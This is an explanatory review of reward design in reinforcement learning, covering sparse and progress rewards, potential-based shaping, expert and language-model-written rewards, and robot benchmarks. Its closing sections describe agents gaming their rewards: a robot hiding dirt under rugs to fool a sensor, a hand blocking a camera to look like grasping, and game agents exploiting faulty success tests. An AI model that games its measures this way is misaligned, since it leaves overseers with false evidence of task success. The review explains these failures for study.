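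It also beat soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm, which rarely reached the goal whether it was trained with a sparse reward, a sparse reward plus hindsight replay, or a dense reward written for the task. The dense-reward agent's return rose during training, so it was learning to collect the reward without completing the task. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that earlier methods had solved these tasks with dense rewards, so the result shows only that one algorithm failed with them in this setup.

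Liu and colleagues say they lack a clear theoretical understanding of why the method works so well. Their experiments rule out the explanation that the policy specialises in the one goal, because training it only on that goal made it worse. The method also stopped working well when a single network replaced the product of two vectors, which suggested that the vectors drive exploration.

Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, supply part of the missing theory. They prove, under an assumption about how well training aligns the vectors, that the policy maximises an implicit reward of $\psi(s)^\top\psi(g)$ at each state $s$ it visits. This reward is high where the agent's representation of a state resembles its representation of the goal. At the start of training, the network represents all states similarly,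 so they all resemble the goal. To tell visited states apart, the network must then spread out their vectors, and in a simplified setting the similarity to the goal falls to zero along paths that don't contain the goal. The agent therefore moves on to states whose similarity to the goal is still high. After a success, the states on the successful path become more similar to the goal, and the agent returns to them.

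In effect, the method generates its own progress reward and keeps revising it. Bastankhah and colleagues tested this by giving one patch of a four-room maze the same vector as the goal. The agent often detoured through the patch, even in rollouts where it later reached the real goal. They also reproduced the pattern on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, using a version with no neural network. When they replaced the vectors with a plain table of similarity scores, learning took about 100 times as much experience. They have no guarantee on how much experience the method needs, and in the worst case it might have to search every state.

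### Deeper networks and longer tasks

Most networks in reinforcement learning have two to five layers. Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, trained contrastive agents with up to 1,024 layers. They measured how many of the 1,000 steps in a rollout the agent spent near its goal. Going from 4 layers to 64 raised that number from 308 to 762 on a task where an arm pushes an object, from 13 to 649 for a simulated humanoid, and from 61 to 441 for a four-legged "ant" in a large maze.

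The gains from adding layers often came in jumps. With 4 layers the humanoid fell over or threw itself towards the target, and with 16 it walked there. In a maze with a wall in the way, a 256-layer agent learned to vault over it. In another maze, where the agent has to start by moving away from the goal, a 4-layer critic gave high scores to places that were close to the goal in a straight line but on the wrong side of a wall. The 64-layer critic's scores followed the corridor. So even when the objective defines distance in time, a small network can learn something closer to straight-line distance.

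Deeper networks didn't always help. Standard algorithms, including two with hindsight replay, gained nothing beyond four layers. When Wang and colleagues trained contrastive agents on fixed datasets, performance fell sharply with depth in two of three environments. A deep network that learned only from a shallow agent's rollouts did about as badly as a shallow one, so extra layers can't make up for states the shallow agent never visited. Training the humanoid took 11 hours with 64 layers, compared with 1.5 hours with four.

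Park and colleagues extended the approach to longer tasks by adding waypoints between the current state and the goal. Their method represents both as learned vectors on a sphere, applies a learned rotation that accounts for the direction of time, and then interpolates between them to produce the waypoints. It uses more waypoints when the goal is far off and fewer as the task nears completion. The policy aims for the furthest waypoint that the critic rates as reachable.

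The agent learned to build towers of up to eight cubes without rewards, demonstrations or easier practice goals chosen to lead up to the hard ones. Versions with a fixed number of waypoints made little progress on the eight-cube tower. Some of these tasks let the agent apply forces directly to the cubes. With a gripper, it learned to stack five cubes, a task at which none of the five comparison methods ever succeeded. All the experiments ran in simulation and gave the agent the exact state as input. Park and colleagues have not tested the method with camera images or physical robots, and they note that the amount of practice required would be costly on hardware.

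### Learning the task before learning to see

Jain and colleagues take a different approach, based on the idea that agents with cameras struggle because they must learn to see and to plan at the same time. Their method, GridToPix, separates the two. It first trains an agent in a gridworld, a simplified copy of the environment in which the agent receives the positions of walls, objects and goals directly. This agent learns from terminal reward, meaning the only reward that depends on the goal comes at the end. A second agent, which sees only images, then learns to imitate the first. The second agent doesn't need the gridworld after training.

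They tested this on walking to a point in a home, on two agents carrying furniture together, and on a small football game with three attackers against a defender and a goalkeeper. The first two rows below are success rates and the third is the average game score.

| Task | Terminal reward, images only | Terminal reward, GridToPix | Progress reward, images only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 0.2% | 81.8% | 79.0% |
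| Furniture moving | 0.8% | 24.6% | 58.4% |
| Football | 0.07 | 0.63 | 0.6 |

GridToPix made up for the missing progress reward in navigation and football, but in furniture moving it closed less than half of the gap between terminal and progress reward. Part of the remaining gap arose before any images were involved, since the gridworld agent succeeded 56% of the time with terminal reward and 76% with a progress reward.

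Jain and colleagues argue that terminal rewards are generally easier to write than progress rewards, because checking whether an agent has arrived is easier than calculating how far it still has to go. In furniture moving, finding the exact shortest path was intractable, so the progress reward used a crude distance along the grid. Even this inexact reward produced the best result from images alone.

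GridToPix requires a gridworld in which every step translates into a step in the full environment. This is manageable for walking through rooms, but would be much harder for a gripper taking a wet plate out from under a pan.

### Starting from a policy that sometimes succeeds

On physical robots, the main way around the exploration problem is now to start with a policy that already succeeds some of the time. Vision-language-action models are large networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. They first learn from human demonstrations, tens of thousands of hours of them according to *RL Token* (2026). *Towards VLA-Dreamer* (2026) observes that reinforcement learning then has to refine actions more than discover them.

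The reward can then be very simple. In *RL Token*, a person labels each rollout at the end, and the reward is 1 for success or 0 for failure (a learned classifier could supply the label instead). *π\*0.6* (2025) turns the same kind of label into a penalty of 1 for each step before the end, plus a large penalty $C_{\text{fail}}$ if the rollout fails. Without $C_{\text{fail}}$, failing after 50 steps would have a return of −50 and succeeding after 300 steps a return of −300, so training would favour quick failure.

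In *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs*, Fang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two-armed robots on three contact-heavy tasks, using one success label per rollout. Success rates rose from 36%, 44% and 12% after demonstrations alone to 92%, 88% and 38%. A success label doesn't distinguish a quick success from a slow one, so their method separately evaluates whether an action keeps success possible and whether it saves time.

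These methods depend heavily on the starting success rate. *PolicyTrim* (2026) describes a common approach that runs a group of rollouts and compares each with the group's average. If all of them fail, or all succeed, they all match the average and the policy learns nothing. In groups of eight, a policy that succeeds 12% of the time produces a mix of successes and failures in about 64% of groups. One that succeeds once in 200,000 attempts produces a mixed group about once in 25,000. At a success rate of 99%, only 8% of groups are mixed, so learning stalls again. *PolicyTrim* adds a reward for saving steps, which still distinguishes between rollouts when they all succeed.

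A pretrained model can also help a separate policy that learns from scratch. *Vision-Language-Action Jump-Starting for Reinforcement Learning Robotic Agents* (2026) uses such a model to suggest occasional actions early in training, and tests this on six tasks in simulation and on some of them with a real arm.

All of these methods need earlier demonstrations of broadly similar tasks. Those demonstrations already contain much of the information about which steps are useful, so a designer can leave out the progress reward.

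### Exploration without regard to damage

None of these methods corrects a badly stated goal. In the bin task, one of Liu and colleagues' policies pushed the block against the wall and flicked it across, while another lifted it and dropped it gently. Both count as successes, though the difference would matter if the block were a mug. When Liu and colleagues gave an agent in a maze an unreachable goal, the agent appeared to head towards it anyway and got stuck.

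Practice can also be destructive. Before its first success, the arm punched the box lid to flip it over and knocked the peg against the box. This does no lasting damage in a simulator, because every rollout starts with intact objects. A physical robot that needed 3,197 attempts to put a lid on a box might break many lids.

Bastankhah and colleagues made a preliminary attempt to steer exploration away from harm. They set the vector for each state in one room of the maze to the opposite of the goal's vector. The agent avoided that room both during and after training, and found other ways to the goal. The researchers had to know in advance which room the agent should avoid.

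## When does rewarding progress change the task?

A designer who doesn't want to wait for the robot to succeed by accident can add a progress reward, which the robot starts to receive long before the mug reaches the rack. Training then maximises the sum of the progress and goal rewards, and the policy with the highest sum may not be the best at the task.

### Rewarding approach but not charging for retreat

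Suppose the mug starts 60 cm from the rack and the robot can move it 5 cm per step. The robot receives 0.01 for every centimetre the mug gets closer, nothing when the mug moves away, and 1 when it is in the rack, which ends the rollout. Carrying the mug straight there takes 12 steps and has an undiscounted return of 0.6 + 1 = 1.6.

The robot can also move the mug 10 cm closer, then 10 cm back, and repeat. Each round trip takes four steps and earns 0.1, so a 200-step rollout earns 5. With a discount factor of 0.99, the loop still earns more, with a return of about 2.2 compared with about 1.5 for putting the mug away directly. Without discounting, the best policy carries the mug back and forth for 188 steps and puts it away in the last 12, for a return of 6.3.

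In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. They first rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. A bicycle on a circle heads towards the goal about half the time, so the agent received reward during that half and no penalty during the other.

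Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduces the problem to a row of states. The agent receives −1 for each step and 100 for reaching the goal. Adding a bonus of 3 for every step forwards changes the total reward for one step forwards and one step back from −2 to +1, so an agent with unlimited time does better by going back and forth forever than by collecting the 100. Subtracting 3 for every step back fixes this by returning the total for the round trip to −2.

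### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a theorem. The designer assigns every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which is usually a guess at how promising the state is. At each step the agent receives, on top of its ordinary reward,

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $s$ is the state before the action, $s'$ is the state after it and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The theorem is that adding $F$ leaves the best policies unchanged, whatever function the designer picks for $\Phi$.

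The proof takes a few lines. Consider a rollout that passes through states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_N$ and has the return $G$ without shaping. The shaping rewards add

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^t \bigl(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\bigr)$$

The first step contributes $+\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ and the second contributes $-\gamma\Phi(s_1)$, which cancel. The same happens to every state in the middle of the rollout, and only the two ends survive:

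$$G_\Phi = G + \gamma^N \Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

This is a telescoping sum. The agent's actions can't affect $\Phi(s_0)$, because the rollout starts there. If rollouts never end, $\gamma$ is below 1, and the potential is bounded, then $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ shrinks to zero as $N$ grows. The sum therefore shifts the return of every rollout from a given start by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Klassen points out that this preserves near-optimal policies as well as optimal ones.

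For the mug, the potential could be −0.01 times its distance from the rack in centimetres. Ignoring discounting, moving the mug 5 cm towards the rack earns 0.05 and moving it 5 cm away loses 0.05, so carrying it back and forth earns nothing overall.

Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that if a shaping reward can't be written as a difference of potentials in this way, adding it makes a worse policy the best one in some worlds. So if a designer doesn't know how the world will respond to the robot's actions, no other kind of shaping is safe in general, apart from changes such as doubling every reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends this result to the full set of changes to a reward that preserve the best policies in a given task.

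### How the rollout ends

Real training rollouts end, so the term $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ matters. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states. Entering the first earns 0 and entering the second earns 100. If the designer gives the first a potential of 1,000 and the second a potential of 10, the agent gets $1000\gamma$ for entering the first and $100 + 10\gamma$ for entering the second. The agent then gets more reward for entering the worse state whenever $\gamma$ exceeds 10/99, which includes every discount factor in normal use.

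Grześ's solution is to set the potential to zero in whatever state a rollout stops, including when it stops because of a time limit. The same state keeps its usual potential in rollouts that continue through it. Canonaco, Ardon and colleagues (2024) likewise warn in *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* that cutting rollouts off at a finite length, which is usually necessary to keep computation manageable, biases this kind of shaping.

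Shaping that follows this rule gives no net credit for partial success. Suppose the kitchen's potential is 0.2 for each object in its place, and ignore discounting. A robot that puts away all five objects collects 1 in progress rewards, loses that 1 at the end, and keeps the goal reward of 1. A robot that puts away four collects 0.8, loses it at the end, and is left with nothing. A designer who wants to give partial credit has to put it in the underlying reward, where it counts as part of the task.

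The guarantee also requires the shaping reward to use the same discount factor as training. Without discounting, every policy must be certain to reach an end state eventually, and that state must have zero potential. Grześ notes that the guarantee still holds under fairly mild conditions when the potential changes during training, for example because the agent is learning it.

### Preserving the best policy is not the same as finding it

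Shaping that adds the same amount to every rollout from a given start can help some algorithms, but not those that only compare the totals of whole rollouts. If a robot fails 16 times from the same starting position, its 16 returns are equal to each other with or without shaping.

Shaping helps algorithms that estimate the value of each action from the next reward and the value of the next state. Such an algorithm receives a reward of 0.05 as soon as the mug moves closer, before it has learned about the correction at the end. In the simplest algorithms of this kind, adding the shaping reward has exactly the same effect on learning as starting the value estimates at the potential instead of at zero. The potential influences which actions the agent tries first, and experience gradually overrides it.

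A good potential greatly reduces how far ahead the agent must look. Klassen shows that shaping lowers the value of every state by its potential. If the potential equals the best policy's return from each state, all the shaped values are zero, and the agent can find the best action by looking one step ahead. Nobody knows that potential in advance, but a rough estimate may be enough. Ng and colleagues used a grid where a move goes as intended 80% of the time and each step has a reward of −1. They estimated the value of a square as minus its distance from the goal divided by 0.8.

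For a task with five subgoals in a fixed order, their estimate was

$$\Phi(s) = -\frac{5 - n - 0.5}{5}\,t$$

where $n$ is the number of subgoals already reached and $t$ is a guess at how many steps the whole task takes. The 0.5 presumably reflects that the agent is on average halfway to the next subgoal. If tidying the kitchen takes about 300 steps, a state with three objects put away would have a potential of −90.

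A bad hint can still ruin training, because the theorem concerns which policy is best, not which policy the algorithm finds. For example, a potential based on straight-line distance would reward the robot for pushing a mug against a closed cupboard door. *Keeping Your Distance* reports that learning with simple distance-to-goal rewards often gets stuck in this way, at a policy that small changes can't improve. That fits the failure of Andrychowicz and colleagues' distance-based rewards.

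### The progress reward for room rearrangement

*Visual Room Rearrangement* (Weihs, Deitke and colleagues, 2021) introduced the two-phase challenge that Deitke and colleagues review, in which an agent walks through a tidy room and later has to restore it. The challenge runs in AI2-THOR, a simulator of household rooms. Its reward is close to potential-based shaping, and the difference between them shows what the agent is being trained to do.

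Each object has an "energy" between 0 and 1 that measures how far it is from its goal. Something that opens but can't be picked up, such as a fridge, has an energy of 0 if its openness, on a scale from 0 to 1, is within 0.2 of the goal, and 1 otherwise. For an object the agent can pick up, the energy depends on how the box around the object compares with the box around its goal position.

| Condition of the object | Energy |
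|---|---|
| Broken | 1 |
| 2 metres or more from its goal position | 1 |
| 1 metre away | 0.75 |
| Touching its goal position without overlapping it | 0.5 |
| Overlapping by 30% | 0.1 |
| Overlapping by 50% or more | 0 |

Call the total energy of the room $D$. At each step the agent's reward is the drop in $D$, and at the end of the rollout it also pays a penalty equal to the $D$ that remains. If $D_0$ is the energy at the start and $D_N$ the energy at the end, the undiscounted return is

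$$(D_0 - D_N) - D_N = D_0 - 2D_N$$

The total reward for progress depends only on the first and last states. An agent therefore loses no reward by moving a chair out of the way and later putting it back, and it can't gain reward by going around a loop of states.

But this reward has no separate term for success. The agent maximises it by minimising the energy left at the end, which is a different task from restoring every object. Like the average distance that Batra and colleagues rejected as a score, it can favour five near misses over four perfect placements. Five objects that each overlap their goals by 30% leave an energy of 0.5, while four restored perfectly and one left across the room leave an energy of 1. The challenge's strict score reverses that ranking because it counts only objects that ended up in the right place. It also gives zero to any agent that misplaced something else.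 Weihs and colleagues make such near misses less likely by letting the agent's "place" action put an object exactly where it belongs whenever that spot is visible and within 1.5 metres. The reward also has flat regions. Moving an object from 5 metres to 3 metres from its goal earns nothing, and breaking an object that is already 2 metres from its goal brings no immediate penalty.

Weihs and colleagues trained with a discount factor of 0.99, and their reward subtracts one energy from another without the factor $\gamma$ that the theorem calls for. The discounted return is

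$$D_0 \;-\; (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{N-1} \gamma^{t-1} D_t \;-\; 2\gamma^{N-1} D_N$$

The middle term is a running penalty of 1% of the remaining disorder per step, so the agent does better to tidy early. For disorder that the agent can't fix, the last term favors ending the episode later, because delay shrinks the final penalty. An agent that changes nothing and stops at once has a return of $-D_0$. If it changes nothing for 200 steps, its return is about $-0.14\,D_0$. So an agent that hasn't learned to tidy the room does better to wander until time runs out than to issue the "done" command.

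In the walkthrough phase, the agent receives a reward the first time it sees each object in a rollout, plus a final reward for the share of objects it has seen. Looking at the same mug twice adds no reward, so this is another way to prevent the agent from collecting reward in a loop, but it requires a memory of what the agent has already seen.

In the easier version, with both rooms visible at once, agents trained on the energy reward restored the whole room in only 0.7% and 1.1% of test cases, depending on the network. The best agent that learned by imitating a scripted expert succeeded in 3.2% of cases, while the expert itself, which could read every object's true position from the simulator, succeeded in 83.4%. In the two-phase version, the agents imitated the expert while tidying, and the best succeeded in 0.3% of cases.

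Other measurements suggest that the reward-trained agents had learned to leave most objects alone. On average, they changed 0.3 or 0.4 objects per test room and left 98% or 99% of the energy in place. When they did move something, they generally put it in the right place. The imitators moved up to three times as many objects and restored more whole rooms, but on average they left a room with 4% to 11% more energy than it started with. Measured by the energy reward, doing almost nothing was therefore the better policy. Weihs and colleagues conclude that the reward-trained agents quickly got stuck in local optima.

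Later progress on this benchmark owes little to better rewards. *SplatR* (P S, Melnik and Nandi, 2024) builds a three-dimensional model of the tidy room during the walkthrough. When the agent returns, it renders the tidy room from its current viewpoint, compares that image with its camera view, and moves whatever differs. This method scored 36.35% on the strict metric in the two-phase version, compared with about 15% for the best entry in 2022, but restored the entire room only 3.85% of the time. TIDEE, an older system, scored 28.94% on the strict metric when combined with a rule to try opening everything, but restored the entire room 11.70% of the time.

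That rule worked because the "open" action in the original challenge automatically set an object's openness to its goal value, and did nothing if the object already matched. According to the documentation in Allen Institute for AI's *ai2thor rearrangement*, trying the action on every object therefore had no downside, and a later version of the challenge made the action toggle between open and closed.

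Mangannavar, Fern and Tadepalli (2024), in *Hierarchical Object-Oriented POMDP Planning for Object Rearrangement*, study a task in which the agent is told where each object should go, but the 10 to 20 objects are spread over two to four rooms and can obstruct one another. Two objects may occupy each other's goal positions, so one has to be moved elsewhere first. A reward for immediate progress gives poor guidance here because that first move may not bring any object closer to its goal.

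Their method plans ahead instead of relying on such guidance. Its planner receives 50 for placing an object at its goal if the spot is free, another 50 for finishing with everything in place, and a penalty for each movement. As written, the reward doesn't subtract the 50 when an object leaves its goal, the same gap as in the bicycle reward. Moving an object off its goal and back again would increase the total reward if it took fewer than 50 actions, unless something else in the planner prevents it.

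### Stacking Lego bricks

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, studied a progress reward that is not potential-based. A simulated arm with a three-fingered gripper had 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds, to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. The reward at each step depended on the stage the arm had reached:

- 0.125 while the fingers were around the first brick
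- 0.25 while the brick was at least 3 cm above the table
- 1.0 while the bricks were stacked

A smoother version added rewards that rose from 0 to 0.125 as the fingers approached the first brick and from 0.25 to 0.5 as the held brick approached the second.

Each of four rewards was used to train ten agents. The experiment was then repeated with some rollouts starting with the brick already in the gripper.

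| Reward | All rollouts start with both bricks on the table | Some start with a brick in the gripper |
|---|---|---|
| Stacking only | Learned nothing | Learned nothing |
| Stacking and grasping | Learned to grasp, very slowly | Some agents learned to stack |
| Stacking, grasping and reaching | Learned to grasp sooner, but not to stack | Improved |
| All of these plus the gradual rewards | Learned to stack | Learned to stack faster and more reliably |

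So the arm needed a lot of guidance to learn the task from scratch. With the full reward, it learned the task in just under 10 million steps of experience, equivalent to less than ten hours on 16 robots.

Designing that reward went wrong in at least three ways. In one version, the rewards for reaching and grasping led the arm to learn a grip that was unsuitable for stacking. In another, the code measured the brick's height from the wrong point, and the arm learned to flip the brick over to collect the grasping reward. In a third, the arm picked up the brick and kept holding it, because the grasping reward would stop before the stacking reward began.

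The arm can earn more reward by holding the brick than by trying to stack it. Suppose it is holding the brick with 100 steps left, and holding earns 0.25 per step, or 25 in total. Suppose also that after letting go, it earns nothing for 20 steps while the brick settles, then 1 per step for the remaining 80 if the stack succeeds and nothing if it fails. If the attempt succeeds with probability $p$, its expected reward is $80p$, which exceeds 25 only if $p$ is above about 31%. An arm that is still learning to stack will usually succeed less often than that, so it earns less by practising than by holding on. With 26 steps left, holding earns more than even a certain success, 6.5 compared with 6.

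The gradual reward gives the arm more for holding its brick, nearly 0.5 per step when it hovers just above the second brick. The chance of success needed to justify letting go therefore rises to about 63%. Yet this was the only reward with which the arm learned to stack from the table, presumably because a brick released directly over its target is likely enough to land correctly to exceed that threshold.

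Potential-based shaping would remove the incentive to hold on. If the state "brick in hand" has a potential of 0.25 and there is no discounting, the arm gains 0.25 when it picks the brick up and loses 0.25 when it lets go or time runs out. Holding the brick earns nothing further, so any chance of success makes letting go worthwhile. The theorem also covers the other two errors, since it holds for any potential, including one computed from the wrong point on the brick. Flipping the brick could still waste a lot of training time, and an algorithm might still converge on a clumsy grip, but neither would be part of the best policy unless the underlying task rewarded it.

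Popov and colleagues avoided these problems in another way, by changing where rollouts start rather than the reward. They ran a controller that could already stack for a random number of steps, then let the learning agent take over. Some rollouts therefore began a moment before success, and others much earlier. With these starts and only the plain reward for stacking, all ten agents learned to stack reliably within a million steps, or less than an hour on 16 simulated robots. The plain reward had not been enough when rollouts started only from two hand-picked situations, with the brick on the table or in the gripper.

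Starting the agent near a solution leaves the designer's reward unchanged, so it adds nothing new for the agent to exploit. But this method requires a person or controller that can already do much of the task, and a way to put the robot into states near the solution.

### How well do experts write rewards?

Popov and colleagues found their three errors by watching the arm and revising the reward. Most people in the field work this way. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, and 92% said they had designed their latest reward by trial and error. The study then tested what this process produces.

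The test task takes place on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent should spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. The designer chooses four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The designer can immediately write down a correct answer, which is 1 for not hungry and 0 for hungry, regardless of thirst.

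Thirty people with training in reinforcement learning each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. The available algorithms could learn from the correct sparse reward, but 97% of participants added rewards for other things anyway. 53% submitted a reward whose best policy was not the best for the task in at least some layouts of the grid.

Booth and colleagues found that 83% of participants ranked states by how good they seemed, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. One typical participant gave 1 to being neither hungry nor thirsty (the best state), −1 to being both (the worst), and 0.3 to being hungry but not thirsty (in between). The best policy for that reward is to stay at the water and drink forever, collecting 0.3 on most steps, because walking to the food is riskier. When food and water are nine steps apart, an agent that has just drunk has only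 about a 39% chance of reaching the food before it gets thirsty again.

This is the same mistake as Popov's reward for holding the brick. "Hungry but not thirsty" is better than "hungry and thirsty", just as holding the brick is better than not holding it, but rewarding the agent for every step it spends in the better state gives it a reason to stay there. A potential would let these experts express the same ranking of states safely, because the agent would be rewarded for moving up the ranking and penalized for moving down.

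Booth and colleagues also found that a reward can suit one learning algorithm, or one setting of it, and fail with another, which they call overfitting. They trained agents on 5,196 rewards and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did at the real task. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 produced an almost unrelated ranking, with a correlation of 0.07, where 1 means identical order. One reward led to almost complete failure at 0.99 and good performance at 0.8. When they compared four algorithms using 107 rewards, the correlations between rankings ranged from −0.08 to 0.25.

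The participants' own rewards showed the same effect. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in at least the easy layouts, 68% had discarded a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. One person abandoned a reward that scored about 138,000 with a particular algorithm for one that scored about 1,000 with the same algorithm.

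These percentages come from one toy task, and "expert" included anyone who had passed an in-depth course, so seven of the thirty were undergraduates. The overfitting figure is somewhat harsh because it comes from testing the rewards with standard algorithms and settings rather than the ones each participant had chosen. But real tasks have far more than four numbers to get wrong, and rarely have a known correct answer.

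Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once to state the task and once to help a particular algorithm learn. Potential-based shaping does this and guarantees that the second reward has the same optimal policies as the first. The second reward can still overfit to one algorithm, since a potential that speeds up that algorithm may slow down another.

### Rewards written by language models

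Trial and error is tedious for people, so researchers have automated it. In 2023 Ma, Liang and colleagues introduced Eureka, in which a language model writes the reward as computer code. The model, GPT-4 in the original experiments, receives a description of the task and the source code of the simulated environment. It writes 16 candidate rewards, and the system trains a policy with each. The system then scores the policies with a separate task metric written by a person, which can be as simple as whether a cabinet door is open at the end.

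The system keeps the best candidate and gives the language model a summary of training, including how each reward term changed over time. If one term stayed constant, for example, the model might rescale or replace it. The model then writes another 16 candidates, and the cycle runs five times.

Eureka's rewards beat rewards written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks, with an average improvement of 52% on a normalised score. The comparison favoured the human rewards, because the learning algorithm's settings had been tuned for them. Many of the generated rewards correlated only weakly with the human ones, so the language model wasn't just copying familiar designs.

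With Eureka, the designer supplies a metric for good performance instead of a progress reward, and such a metric is much closer to a statement of the final goal. The generated reward doesn't need to be potential-based or even make sense to a reader, because Eureka uses the metric to score the policy that the reward produces. If the metric measures stacking, a candidate reward that teaches the arm to hold on to the brick forever scores zero, and Eureka drops it. Each candidate requires a full training run, which is practical in a fast simulator but hardly ever on physical robots.

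The search also selects rewards that work with one algorithm and its settings, so Booth and colleagues' finding about overfitting probably applies to it. They made the same point about earlier automated methods, which typically fix the reward before tuning everything else.

Later systems changed how the search works. *R\** (2025) chooses the reward's terms and their weights separately. The language model recombines terms from earlier candidates. It also writes several small programs that compare two stretches of behaviour and pick the better one. Where these programs agree, the system uses their choices to adjust the weights.

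### When the metric is wrong

All of this depends on the task metric being correct. Booth and colleagues acknowledge that their study assumed a correct metric, and that writing one is often hard in itself. A search like Eureka's discards candidate rewards that lead to low scores, but it keeps and builds on any candidate that leads to high scores because of a flaw in the metric.

Suppose the metric for lifting a brick measures height at the wrong point on the brick, as Popov's reward did, so that a flipped brick counts as lifted. Suppose also that one candidate reward in 20 happens to teach flipping, which scores higher than proper lifting because it is quicker. A person who writes a single reward then has a 5% chance of getting an arm that flips the brick. If a search tries 16 candidates independently and keeps the one with the highest score, the chance is 56%, and with 80 candidates it is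 98%. In practice the later candidates aren't independent, because the language model bases them on the current winner. Once that winner is a reward that teaches flipping, this would tend to raise the chance further.

A metric can also be accurate but too narrow. A walking robot's speed in simulation is easy to measure, but it doesn't show whether the gait would damage real motors. *DrEureka* (2024), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, addressed this for four-legged robots by instructing the language model to write rewards that also encourage safe behaviour. This requires the designer to know which dangers to mention and the language model to turn them into suitable reward terms.

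*REvolve* (2025) replaces the written metric with human judgement. People watch pairs of videos of the trained policies and choose the better one, and the system uses those choices to decide which rewards to keep. This suits tasks such as driving, where a formula for good behaviour is hard to write. A person watching the video would probably not mistake a flipped brick for success, but could miss an error that the camera doesn't show. The search would then favour that error, just as it favours a flaw in a written metric.

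## How do agents earn the reward without doing the task?

In Popov's experiment, a robot arm earned its grasping reward by flipping a brick, because the code measured the brick's height at the wrong point. Similar errors can occur in the test, the measurement or the simulator. Suppose the reward depends on the predicate in(mug, rack). The test may be wrong, for example because a threshold on the mug's coordinates also accepts a mug that the gripper is still holding inside the rack. The measurement may be wrong even if the test is sound, for example because a mug in front of the rack looks in the camera image as if it were inside. The simulator may be wrong and let the mug pass through a closed cupboard door, so that it really does end up in the rack.

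Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 26 accounts of unexpected behaviour by learning systems in *AI Finds A Way*, 16 of them new and told by the researchers involved. They divide reward hacking by whether it exploits a flaw in the reward or in the environment, but say the boundary is fuzzy. For agents that depend on cameras and other sensors, it also helps to separate bad tests from bad measurements, because they need different fixes.

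### Tests that accept the wrong states

OpenAI trained an agent to play Minecraft with a keyboard and mouse, first by imitating videos of human players and then by reinforcement learning that rewarded it for obtaining useful items such as a crafting table. A player who clicks on an item in the game's recipe book and closes the inventory at the right moment will see the item in the inventory without having made it. This phantom item requires no materials and has no use, but the reward code counted it. The agent learned the trick and, without a real crafting table, couldn't make even a wooden pickaxe.

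In NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, another agent had to find a character called the Oracle several levels down. It passed the test for success in 40% of its attempts, an unprecedented rate, without leaving the first level. There it hunted for a yellow mold, killed it and ate it. Eating the mold causes hallucinations, during which every monster on the screen keeps changing its appearance at random. Eventually a monster next to the agent looked like the Oracle, and the test counted this as success. This case borders on a measurement error, since a test that used the Oracle's true position would have counted the attempt as a failure.

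### A hand in front of the camera

The best-known measurement error comes from Christiano and colleagues' method for learning a reward from human judgement. A person watches two short clips of the agent and picks the better one, a reward model learns to predict these choices, and the agent trains on the model's scores. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object.

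The people who judged the clips understood that the goal was to grasp the object, but from a single viewpoint, a hand in front of an object can look much like a hand around it. Presumably some of the robot's early movements happened to look like grasps, people preferred those clips, and training made the movements more common. The robot could learn this behavior without any notion of a viewer. The researchers solved the problem by drawing thick white lines in the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

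### A cleaning robot that hides the dirt

Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, deliberately built a measurement error into a small world so that the error's size would be known exactly. A robot has 40 steps on a grid of 25 cells, which includes four dirty cells and a bin. It can vacuum up one unit of dirt at a time and carry it to the bin, or cover the dirt with a rug. A sensor counts the cells that don't look dirty, but it can't see under rugs. The true objective is the number of units delivered to the bin.

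The robot's reward was the change in the sensor's count, plus potential-based shaping to help it find the dirt. Covering a dirty cell and vacuuming it both raise the count by 1, so the reward gives the robot no reason to go to the bin. After 500 training rollouts, its final policy covered two dirty cells and delivered nothing to the bin.

The remedy subtracts 2 from the reward each time the robot covers dirt, and 2 more if it is still carrying dirt when time runs out. By then, every unit that the sensor no longer sees is in the bin, under a rug or still in the robot. If each unit under a rug or in the robot has a cost of 1, then

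$$\text{gain in sensor count} = \text{units delivered} + \text{cost}$$

Subtracting twice the cost from both sides leaves the units delivered minus the cost. So, ignoring discounting and shaping, the penalised reward is the true objective with a further penalty for hiding dirt. The sensor count and the penalty together contain the same information as the true reward, although Osei stresses that the robot never receives that reward in training. The remedy therefore requires a designer who knows every way to fool the sensor and can detect each one. A designer who could detect dirt under a rug could just correct the sensor instead of adding a penalty.

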